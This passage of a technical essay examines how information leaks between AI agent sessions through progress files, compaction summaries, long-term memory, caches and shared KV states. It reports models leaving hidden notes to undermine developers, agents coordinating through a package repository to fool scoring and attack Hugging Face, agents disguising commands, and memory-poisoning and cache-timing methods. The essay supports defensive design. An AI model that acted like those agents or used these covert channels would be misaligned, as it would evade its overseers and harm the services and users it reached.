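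Very little isolation is left between these agents. In principle, an overseer can trace every change through Git, but 100,000 lines are a lot to read. Carlini, who used to look for security flaws professionally, was concerned that programmers might deploy software they had never personally checked. The logs may also be incomplete, because the simple loop Carlini started from names each session's log after the latest change saved to Git. If a session ends without saving a change, the next session uses the same log name and overwrites the earlier log.

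Fresh containers provide some containment by removing stray processes and any files an agent never uploaded. This is useful, since one agent accidentally shut down its own loop with a command that killed every running shell. But an uploaded change reaches all the other agents. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests. These block changes that break something they cover, but not harmful changes that pass or misleading notes. The setup doesn't limit long plans either, because agents keep lists of remaining tasks and failed approaches for later agents.

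### What an empty context still removes

A new session still loses everything that earlier sessions didn't write down. In the compiler project, the sessions generated 140 million tokens. At roughly ten tokens per line, the 100,000 lines of code contain about a million of those, less than 1%. Some of the rest went into notes, commands and code that other agents later replaced, but most of the reasoning behind the compiler probably never reached another session.

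Many harnesses use compaction rather than giving a long-running agent an empty context. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic compares the two approaches in later work on harness design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it believed it was near its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, but starting a fresh agent with a handover file did. Opus 4.5 had largely stopped finishing early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent as one continuous session with compaction.

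Anthropic introduced resets to improve performance and removed them once a better model no longer needed them. Any isolation the resets provided was a side effect, and it disappeared with them. Builders who rely on that isolation for safety need to make resets a requirement, even if the agents work just as well without them.

Anthropic kept the agent that built the app separate from the agent that judged it. Agents tend to praise their own work, and a separate judge doesn't have the builder's reasoning in its context. The two communicated through files, in which they agreed on what to build and how to test it, and one such agreement had 27 criteria. In a trial with Opus 4.5, the complete harness, which also included a planning agent, produced a video game maker whose games could be played. A single agent's version looked fine, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness cost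 over 20 times as much, and this was only one example. Even as a separate agent, the judge was too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work, and it took several rounds of changes to its instructions to improve this.

A harness can also keep what compaction throws away. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs everything that happens in a session outside the model's context. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The model can also look up what happened just before a certain action. Anthropic argues for keeping everything because nobody can reliably predict which details a later step will need. The log is good for oversight, but an agent with access to it can recover material that a reset would have removed.

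Agents in the service can also share information by handing each other the sandboxes in which they run code, a channel that a builder could miss. The receiving agent gets any files the previous agent left there, even if its own context starts empty. Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens out of the sandboxes. Otherwise, an attacker could inject an instruction that makes an agent read a token, then use the token to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

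### Unwanted notes in training and tests

The files described so far worked roughly as their designers intended. Models have also used persistent text against their developers' wishes, and the clearest cases come from training and tests.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an early example of a model trying to influence its later sessions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that in some tests an early version of the model left hidden notes for future instances of itself in order to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo advised against releasing that version, though it thought such attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

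In *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves*, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) describes a later case, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. During training, some models wrote unauthorised instructions into their compaction summaries, which they used to continue after a context reset. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries that resembled jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model ignore its rules. At least one bogus instruction did change later behaviour. This can happen easily with compaction summaries because the model has to rely on them to continue the work. Popular AI concludes that builders should treat any stored text that a later agent reads and trusts as a security boundary.

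The largest case involved agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from each other. In July 2026, it ran tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking ability. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all installed software through the same package repository. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents turned this repository into a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a few days. The repository had not been designed to keep its users apart, and Wijk and colleagues explain that the permissions an agent needed to install software also let it post messages.

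Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a general way to fool the automatic scoring. About ten hours after one agent started the board, another agent with the same task found the board. The founder gave the newcomer a file of its work so far, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of other agents. Some agents set up automatic signals that sent information to the board after they had stopped running. The equivalence argument allows for this continuity.

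Wijk and colleagues judged that the group also achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have managed alone. One reason was that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The search for clues about the scoring led to a real attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined quickly, although they recognised that it was outside their assignment. An agent that might have been harmless alone could therefore join an attack soon after it found the board.

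The incident also shows the limits of inspecting agents afterwards. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent disguised the command it really ran at least once. All the cases they saw were small, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But an overseer who relies on such transcripts needs a record that the agents can't influence. The investigators' figures are also somewhat uncertain, because they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, and their data left out a small part of the activity.

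These tests differed from normal use. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do, and an internal research model was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. But agents had already used the repository to communicate in May, two months before the attack. OpenAI doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself, but says it can create risks.

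### Evidence from ordinary use

There is less evidence from everyday use than from tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers both evaluations and everyday work inside the company. It groups the unintended actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data, and using shortened web addresses to evade limits on a tool. None of these categories is about one session leaving something for another. That absence is weak evidence about what Claude leaves in its own progress files, because all four categories concern how it dealt with outside systems and the limits on its access to them.

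## Deciding what may enter long-term memory

A progress file belongs to one project, and every session on that project reads it. Long-term memory can hold records from years of conversations, emails and tasks, and the memory system picks a few of them for each new session, usually without showing the user which ones. Builders can limit how much old sessions affect new ones by deciding what the system may store, how long it keeps each record and which sessions may receive it.

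### How a record gets from one session to another

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four events that make an agent write to long-term memory:

1. A user, or a text the agent is reading, tells it to remember something.
2. The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems useful, and it decides that something is.
3. The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent summarises what happened.
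4. The agent finishes a task and saves the procedure as a reusable "skill".

The instruction fixes what the agent stores in the first case, while the model decides in the other three. Some systems then keep the text word for word, and others keep a summary or a list of extracted facts. A system may also combine a new record with an old one or delete the old one.

To find records later, many systems turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts on similar topics. They compare the embedding *q* of the new request with the embedding *m* of each record:

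similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

The system copies the few highest-scoring records, often three to five, into the context. The score measures only whether two texts are about similar things, so a record can score high even if it is false, outdated or meant for another user.

Some agents skip the ranking. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads its saved memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw, another agent, searches its memory only when the model calls the search tool.

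### A sentence from session 1 in session 40

Suppose a hospital's staff share one agent. In session 1, in June 2026, a manager asks how many patients the hospital admitted last year and adds "for this report, count the past 12 months". The agent answers correctly and stores this record:

```
"Last year" means the past 12 months.
```

In session 40, in September, a nurse asks how many patients the hospital admitted last year. She needs the figure for 2025, which is 1,180. The agent retrieves the record and answers 1,265, the number since the previous September. The example extends one from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*. Somebody could have stopped the sentence at any of these points:

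| Point | What happens | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to write | The agent judges that a definition may be useful later | A rule against storing instructions for a single task |
| Rewriting | The agent drops "for this report" | Keeping the user, task and date with the definition |
| Merging | In session 12, the system adds the definition to a record of hospital reporting rules | A ban on merging records from different users |
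| Keeping | The record stays in the store for three months | An expiry date, such as the day the report was due |
| Ranking | The record scores highly because it contains "last year" | A filter by user or task before the ranking |
| Entering the context | The definition appears above the nurse's question without a source | A check on whether it applies to her |
| Answering | The agent gives only the number | Stating the period, so that the nurse notices |

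The nurse's question and the database would have produced 1,180 without the manager's session, so session 40 is not isolated from session 1.

### Planted records

An attacker can use the same route on purpose. A planted record affects a later session only if the system stores it, retrieves it and acts on it:

P(effect) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The first factor is often close to 1, so it can make an attack look more successful than it is.

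In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. All users of an agent shared one memory, and the attacker was an ordinary user who could only send requests. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended memory record, and 76.8% of later requests on the targeted subject went wrong in the way the attacker intended. That error rate ranged from 57% for one medical database to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

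The attack succeeds much less often if the memory already contains correct records on the same subject. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the medical version with GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but under 7% of the time with six ordinary records in place, two of them about the targeted patient. Those two resembled the later question more closely than the planted records did, so the agent often retrieved them instead. When the agent retrieved ten records rather than three, the success rate rose to 38%. The experiment used only one pair of patients and one question, so the exact rates mean little, but the result gives builders a reason to retrieve few records.

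Attackers don't need an account either. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed the attack text in documents that a user gives to an assistant. GPT-5.5 stored the false record in up to 99.8% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 records meant to influence later actions. Once a record reached a later context, it led to the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. From start to finish, with a separate program managing the memory, the attack steered later behaviour in 41–74% of the conversational tests.

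In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked five memory systems, each running on four models, through emails and calendar invitations. The systems stored about 98% of the planted records, and the attack changed the agent's later behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL was the least vulnerable system overall, at 28–63% depending on the model. It stores past attempts at tasks, which the model seems to treat as examples rather than facts.

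Memory design can greatly affect how vulnerable a system is to planted records, even when the model stays the same. Dash and colleagues tested Hermes and OpenClaw in a total of 3,240 cases, with both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes stored 67% of the planted records, and 65% of those affected a later session. OpenClaw stored 34%, and 17% of those did. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall attack success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Hermes saves information more freely and shows it to the model every time, which also makes it convenient for long projects.

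The risk also depends on the kind of record. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared conversation history, memory and reusable skills as carriers and found skills the most vulnerable overall. In tests of 20 models, *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* found that false facts tended to be corrected when they contradicted what a model had learned in training, but stored preferences and personas persisted. Training lets a model detect a false record about the capital of France, but it gives the model no way to check which airline a user prefers.

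### Harm without an attacker

An agent's own experience can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and save strategies that had helped. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. Nobody had retrained the model, so the difference came from the saved strategies.

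Such a change can be sudden. In a simulation of customer service, Shao and colleagues tested an agent on the same ten questions after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until conversation 60 and then got much worse, so testing it only before then would have missed the problem. The logs showed that shortly before the decline, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

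Shao and colleagues also gave seven models hand-written histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of them did. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced the average rate of shortcut-taking from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

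Even a true record can mislead later. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a medical assistant that stores a user's remark that caffeine relieved a headache. The remark may be accurate, but it is a poor basis for later medical advice.

The hospital example belongs to a different group of problems, in which one user's context reaches another user. Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the person who introduced them, such as rounding costs or leaving out messages with links when counting activity. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that GPT-4o had solved without it. They ran each later task with and without the earlier session in the shared memory, essentially the comparison that the definition of step isolation requires. The earlier session changed the outcome in 57–71% of runs, depending on the dataset.

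Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would clash with the later tasks, so these rates apply only when a clash occurs and don't measure how common clashes are. On one of the two medical databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so users had no sign that anything had gone wrong.

### Private information in the wrong session

Information can also reach a session where it doesn't belong because the memory system treats it as relevant. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a chatbot carries information from one area of a user's life into another. For example, a detail about a divorce might turn up in a job application. Giving each user a separate memory store doesn't prevent this, because the information comes from the same user's store.

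When several people share an agent, it has to help each of them without revealing what the others told it in confidence. *GateMem* (2026) tests this with 91 long episodes and 2,218 checks of whether the agent gives people the information they may have, withholds the rest, and stops using information after a request to delete it. These three goals were consistently in tension. Merging makes deletion harder, because removing the manager's original record would leave her definition in the hospital's reporting rules.

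Planted records can also cause leaks. A medical attack by Dong and colleagues, which succeeded 57% of the time, made the agent look up a different patient from the one in the question. Torres and colleagues planted some records to make the agent copy an outsider on the user's emails. When they worded these records as firm instructions, the attack worked every time for some combinations of model and memory system.

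### Recording where each entry came from

A source label lets the system treat a user's own statement differently from a stranger's email. One of the admission policies that Torres and colleagues tested does this with two formulas. A language model scores four properties of a proposed record from 0 to 1, and the system computes:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

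The type score is 1.0 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact details. The origin score is 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The system stores the record if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the system rejects it.

But suppose the email contains a false new address for a colleague, the example Torres and colleagues use to explain their attack. Because the address counts as contact details, its vulnerability is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model considers the address essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, and the system stores it. In the tests, this policy still admitted 70–84% of planted records with Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini. The policy had little effect on the agents' ordinary work.

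It is safer to let the source set an upper limit. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attackers can manipulate trust scores based on content, because confident wording earns a high score. Its alternative takes the lower of the two scores and passes the limit on to every record derived from the original:

trust = min(source score, content score)

An email with a source score of 0.2 and a content score of 0.95 gets the lower of the two, 0.2, and so does any summary of it. Averaging the two scores would give 0.575.

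*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) cryptographically signs every record and logs which earlier records influenced it, so that the system can stop untrusted material from justifying a sensitive action. In a controlled test of the mechanism itself, it reduced the success rate of three kinds of attack to zero and added less than a millisecond per operation. In practice, the protection also depends on correctly estimating which records influenced a summary, and a language model helps make that estimate.

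Labels do little if the system relies on the model to respect them. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) labelled every preference with its user and told the model that other people's preferences were only weak hints. Models still misused them, for instance by applying another customer's preference for business-class flights. A label also can't show that a trusted source is wrong or that its statement has a narrow purpose. The hospital manager, for example, was entitled to define "last year" for her report.

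### Reviewing records before writing them

The strictest policy from Torres and colleagues has a model score each proposed record on seven points, including possible harm, source and contradictions. A second model then looks for signs that the record manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of planted records with the three stronger models and 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A further check at retrieval reduced successful attacks to below 12% for the stronger models and to 20% for Llama. In one memory system that Torres and colleagues examined closely, the stricter settings mostly lowered answer quality by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. These settings also require extra model calls for writing and retrieving.

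Other reviewers have done much worse. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a trust score that combined several checks. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 proposed records and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were planted. All 54 had a perfect score, so a higher threshold wouldn't have helped.

Existing filters for injected instructions also miss many planted records, because a false fact need not contain an instruction. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tested caught 68% of planted records and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of the planted records with obvious signs of an attack but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the filters brought little overall improvement. Dong and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to screen requests. Given a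 specific description of the medical attack, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious requests but none of those against the shopping agent. Given a general warning, it caught 123 of the same 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests.

A reviewer can rewrite a record instead of rejecting it. Yang and colleagues had a model remove anything specific to one user or task before storing a session:

| Shared memory | Later tasks affected without rewriting | With rewriting |
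|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |
| Medical database eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Medical database MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |

The medical agent stores program code along with the conversation, and the rewriting left most of that code unchanged. In the hospital example, deleting the sentence about the past 12 months wouldn't help if the stored database query still counted from today's date. Builders who store code or skills need to check them too, or have the agent write them again from the cleaned description.

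The question given to the reviewer matters too. According to *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a check for relevance, novelty and recency can't detect a fact that the model made up, because a false graduation year is just as relevant as the right one. A reviewer can detect it by checking whether the conversation supports the record. But this check wouldn't stop a false record that came from an attacker's email, because the email supports it.

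### Separate stores for users and tasks

If the nurse's session can't retrieve anything from the manager's store, the definition can't reach her, regardless of how the model would have interpreted it. Separating users' stores is therefore the most direct way to restore isolation between them. It also blocks the attack by Dong and colleagues unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. It doesn't stop a malicious email from affecting the recipient's later sessions, nor does it keep a user's own tasks apart, which requires a separate store for each task.

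Keeping memories separate prevents users and agents from learning from each other. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing multi-agent systems either share everything, which leaks private information, or share nothing, which stops knowledge from spreading. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, is a compromise. As *AIM* (2026) describes it, the system has both private and shared stores and keeps track of what each user and agent has permission to use. *AIM* itself applies permissions in the search index, so other users' private records are never candidates for retrieval. This is much safer than retrieving them and instructing the model not to reveal them.

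Someone still has to decide what goes into the shared store. A hospital would want to share that a database column has a misleading name, but not the manager's definition, even though both look like useful technical notes.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date suits information that stops applying at a known time, such as the manager's report. Other systems reduce a record's trust gradually. If trust halves every 30 days and the threshold is 0.5, a record that starts at 1.0 drops out after 30 days unless something renews it, even if it is correct and useful.

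Little evidence shows that expiry stops attacks. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues included gradual decay in their defence, but with GPT-4o-mini the memory contained nothing to expire. In a simulated retrieval with Gemini, none of the 54 planted records fell below the threshold. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can also plant a record just before the victim uses the agent. Expiry still limits how long an undetected record can do harm, which matters most for mistakes nobody is looking for.

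Age is also a crude measure of whether a record is still useful. *MemGuard* (2026) stores with each record a judgment of whether the original task succeeded, how often agents use the record, and which other records it conflicts with. It uses this information to decide what to retrieve, merge or archive. It scored 2.4 to 7.9 points higher than the best earlier method on four sets of programming and web tasks. These tests measured performance, not safety, and don't show how much of the gain came from retiring old records.

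### Comparing related records

A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence by Wei and colleagues, looks for records that conflict with the rest. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it works out the reasoning each retrieved record would lead to and compares the results. If four records lead the agent to look up patient A and a fifth leads it to patient B, the fifth stands out. A-MemGuard also stores the failure as a lesson for later decisions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops over 95% of attacks and reduces the system's throughput by about 15%.

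This method depends on having enough honest records to compare. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) found that it works against a few planted records but fails when an attacker adds so many consistent ones that they become the majority. The version adapted for *MemForm* (2026) skips the check when there is only one record. Torres and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for memories of plain facts, such as an email address, because they have no chain of reasoning to compare. The manager's definition would probably pass as well, since it may be the only record of what "last year" means.

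Comparing records also makes unusual ones look suspicious, and some of the most valuable records are unusual. If a procedure is recommended in nine records but the tenth contains a warning that it failed yesterday, a majority vote would remove the warning.

### From small tests to products

The risk also exists outside laboratories. Dash and colleagues cite demonstrations or incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. But the rates in these studies are poor predictions for any particular product, whose actual rate could be higher or lower.

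A planted record may be much less effective in a product with thousands of correct records than in a nearly empty test memory. In Dong and colleagues' tests, raising the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 69% to 31% on one medical database, but hardly changed it for the shopping agent. The extra requests were unrelated to the targeted subject, so the size of a memory probably matters less than whether it has correct records on that subject. Even a very large product may have no correct records about a new user, a new project or a rarely discussed colleague.

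The tests by Dash and colleagues often gave the malicious text to the agent directly, with a label and an instruction to treat it as untrusted. Real agents come across such text on their own, usually without a label, so the rates in practice could be higher. Newer models aren't reliably safer, as the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows, so a builder who changes the model needs to measure the rates again.

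Comparisons in which only the memory changed are more likely to carry over. It will probably still be riskier to load every record into every session than to search when needed, and harder to clean stored code than stored conversation. The results for defences are less dependable. Torres and colleagues tested their defence only against attackers who didn't know about it, but anyone attacking a popular product can study its memory rules and rewrite a message until the system stores it.

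## Reusing caches between steps

Builders seldom think of a cache as an input because, unlike long-term memory, it is meant only to save work, not to change what later steps do. Some caches hold finished answers, and others hold the internal values a model computed while reading a text. Some systems now pass those values from one model to another instead of a written message. How much information about one step can reach another depends on which of these a builder uses and on how closely new work must match old work before the system reuses the old result.

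### Stored answers

When a context comes up again in Patchwork, the scheduler repeats the recorded action. If workers are pure functions, as Ought assumed, this passes on no new information, because a new worker who saw context *c* would take the same action, *h*(*c*). At most, a quick answer reveals that somebody has seen the same context before.

A language model that samples its replies isn't a pure function. Suppose it gets 50 × 5019 right 95% of the time, and ten steps need the result. Without a cache, the chance that all ten receive a wrong answer is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With a cache it is 5%, because all ten receive the first worker's answer. The average number of wrong answers stays the same, but the last nine steps now depend on the first. A cache also makes voting useless, because MAKER's lead of three votes would be one answer counted three times.

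Pointers let an error spread even further, to questions that haven't been asked yet. Suppose that in the sorted-list example, the first worker to learn that "a" comes before "b" replies "yes" without opening the answer about the rest of the list. The scheduler will repeat that reply for other lists, because their workspaces look the same, and will report that "a, b, d, c" is sorted.

Ought expected budgets to interfere with this kind of caching because the remaining budget is part of what a worker sees. A context with 937 calls left doesn't match one with 936. One suggested remedy was to round the displayed budget to the nearest power of 10. This also limits the information that passes between siblings, since both workers would see 1,000 and neither could tell exactly how much the previous sub-question had used.

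Another idea was to reuse actions when contexts are "sufficiently similar", and Ought also considered software that learns when two questions probably mean the same thing. This changes the argument because the system now returns *h*(*c′*), where *c′* is a similar question that someone asked earlier, so the answer depends on other steps even if every worker is a pure function. In the hospital, such a cache might match the nurse's question about last year's admissions to the manager's and give whoever asked second the other's figure.

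### What a KV cache contains

A language model represents each token in its input as a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. In each layer, it multiplies the list for token *i* by three fixed matrices to get a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It then computes a weighted average of values, where *d* is the length of a key:

attention(*i*) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

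Both sums run only over token *i* and the tokens before it. The layer combines the result with the old list to produce the new one. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. From the second layer on, they come from a list that already includes a mixture of the earlier tokens, so they depend on all the text before the token and none of the text after it.

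If two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the model will compute the same keys and values for those tokens, however the prompts continue. A server can store them once and reuse them. Results from a cache may differ slightly from freshly computed ones. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the same prompt to OpenAI's embedding model in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, and the results for cached prompts differed by about 0.0001 to 0.00001 in each coordinate. They suspected that the server stored the cache at lower precision. Such a difference could occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks.

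### What response times reveal

Reusing cached work for a prompt that begins the same way as an earlier one also makes the reply start sooner. Gu and colleagues used this speedup to test for caching at 17 companies that sell access to models. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 of these times with 250 from entirely new prompts. In September and October 2024, they detected caching at eight companies, seven of which had at least one cache that all customers shared.

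An attacker could use such a cache to check a guess about what another customer had sent, but recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. Gu and colleagues tried to work out prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token and because each guess was also added to the cache. A prompt built from a known template, with only a few personal details to fill in, might be easier to attack.

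After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five companies made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the shared cache of its embedding model. The tested chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user and expect this to keep much of the speed, since strangers rarely send the same long text. According to *CachePrune* (2026), however, limiting reuse to one user's session drastically reduces cache hits. The loss of speed probably depends on how many users send the same instructions or documents. Workers in one question tree usually share long instructions, so a separate cache for each task should keep much of the benefit.

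Even then, two workers in the task could communicate through the cache. One either sends a text to the model or doesn't, and the other sends the same text and times the reply. This transmits one bit, like the open-file trick on Lampson's list. The second worker needs a clock, but a time limit can serve as one. If a step times out after two seconds, a cache hit can determine whether it returns an answer or an error.

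### A passage behind different text

Reusing caches for identical beginnings saves little when prompts combine several documents in changing orders. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a commercial service where this method could serve only 8% of requests. Many newer systems therefore reuse a passage's cache wherever the passage appears, even when the text before it has changed.

A model with one number per token shows what goes wrong. Let "year" be 2, "rolling" 4 and "calendar" −4. Each value equals the token's number, all visible tokens get equal weight, and the layer adds the average to the old number. For "year", this gives:

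| Text before "year" | Value in layer 1 | Average | Value in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rolling" | 2 | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 | 5 |
| "calendar" | 2 | (−4 + 2) / 2 = −1 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the server stores the cache for "year" from the manager's prompt about a rolling year, then reuses it in the nurse's prompt about a calendar year. Her model then uses a 5 instead of a 1. The word "rolling" isn't in her prompt, but it affects every later token that draws on "year". If the server had computed the cache for "year" alone, her model would use a 4, which is unaffected by the manager's text but also doesn't reflect the word "calendar".

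In real models, these traces can carry useful information. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had a model read worked examples followed by a test question, then deleted the examples' cache and kept only the question's. The model got 62.34% right, compared with 58.42% when it had never read the examples and 63.39% when it kept their cache. The question's cache alone preserved nearly four-fifths of the benefit of reading the examples.

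Computing each passage alone avoids this but can make answers worse. Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *CacheBlend*, asked a model how many more World Cup goals Messi had scored than Ronaldo, with one passage about each player. When they joined two separately computed caches, the model rambled and didn't answer. Their system, CacheBlend, repairs the joined cache by recomputing the stored values that are furthest off, typically for less than 15% of the tokens. In their tests, it produced the first token 2.2 to 3.3 times as fast as full recomputation, with about the same quality.

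*CacheClip* (2025) describes a repaired cache as a hybrid of new and old representations. Shi and colleagues compared repair methods on five models and measured how much of the benefit of reading the documents each method kept. On questions that require several documents, correcting only the positions kept 21%, and CacheBlend kept 44%. A method called KVCOMM kept almost all of it, but saved little time because it recomputed everything for documents it hadn't processed before. KVCOMM also corrects new caches using a pool of examples that *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (2026) describes as "online". Shi and colleagues explain that these corrections come from earlier requests. KVCOMM's quality therefore depends partly on earlier requests, which is the kind of dependence that isolation should prevent.

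Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Request Order Matters*. They simulated an agent that keeps 84 short financial records in its prompt and replaces the oldest one before each request. The model, Qwen3-8B, only had to copy details from one of the records. They ran the same requests in five orders, each time starting with an empty cache that then filled up. With CacheBlend's usual rule for choosing which tokens to recompute, the same prompt produced different answers in 69% of comparisons between orders.

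Recomputing mostly whole records instead of scattered tokens reduced this to 26%, at the same cost. These are the shares of answers that exactly matched those from full recomputation:

| Condition | Scattered tokens | Whole records |
|---|---|---|
| Cache cleared before each request | 94.0% | 92.6% |
| Requests in order of time | 86.8% | 85.4% |
| Four other orders | 19.8–41.5% | 54.3–91.7% |

Three of the other orders were random, to imitate several agents sharing one cache, so a single-agent test could badly underestimate the problem. Rerunning the requests in chronological order reproduced every answer, so a repeatability check would also have missed the problem. The prompt stayed fixed and only the history of other requests changed, so steps in such a system aren't isolated. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct the earlier records from the answers.

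### Caches as messages

Fu and colleagues also use the traces in a cache on purpose. In their method, Cache-to-Cache, one model processes a question, then a small trained network translates the model's KV cache and passes it to a second model. Learned switches select which of the second model's layers receive the translated values. Neither model needs retraining.

The small model Qwen3-0.6B was paired with three different partners in turn. With the partner's translated cache, its average accuracy on four sets of test questions rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and was 3 to 5 points higher than when the partner wrote its analysis as text. In one timing test, the partner took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens of text, while translating the cache took 0.09 seconds.

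*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LatentMAS. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each of the first three feeds its last internal state back in as its next input, instead of turning it into a word, and passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. The system was on average 2.8% to 4.6% more accurate than agents that exchange text, depending on how the agents were arranged. It also ran about four times as fast and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens.

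LatentMAS's text log shows an overseer the agents' instructions and the final answer, but not the plan, criticism or revisions, because the agents never write those down. Zou and colleagues added a debug mode that turns the internal states into text, but the text can leave out something that affects the next agent. The shared cache is also large. In Qwen3-8B, it holds about 74,000 numbers per token, or over a million bits at the usual precision. Most of that capacity probably can't carry a usable message, but Christiano thought that even 100 bits were too many to check.

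Researchers disagree about how sharing caches affects privacy. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches without text could limit how much content a model exposes. *LCGuard* (2026) treats shared caches as an attack surface because they can carry private information and are hard to inspect. The second view seems better supported, since a cache that outsiders can't read can still expose private information to the model that receives it.

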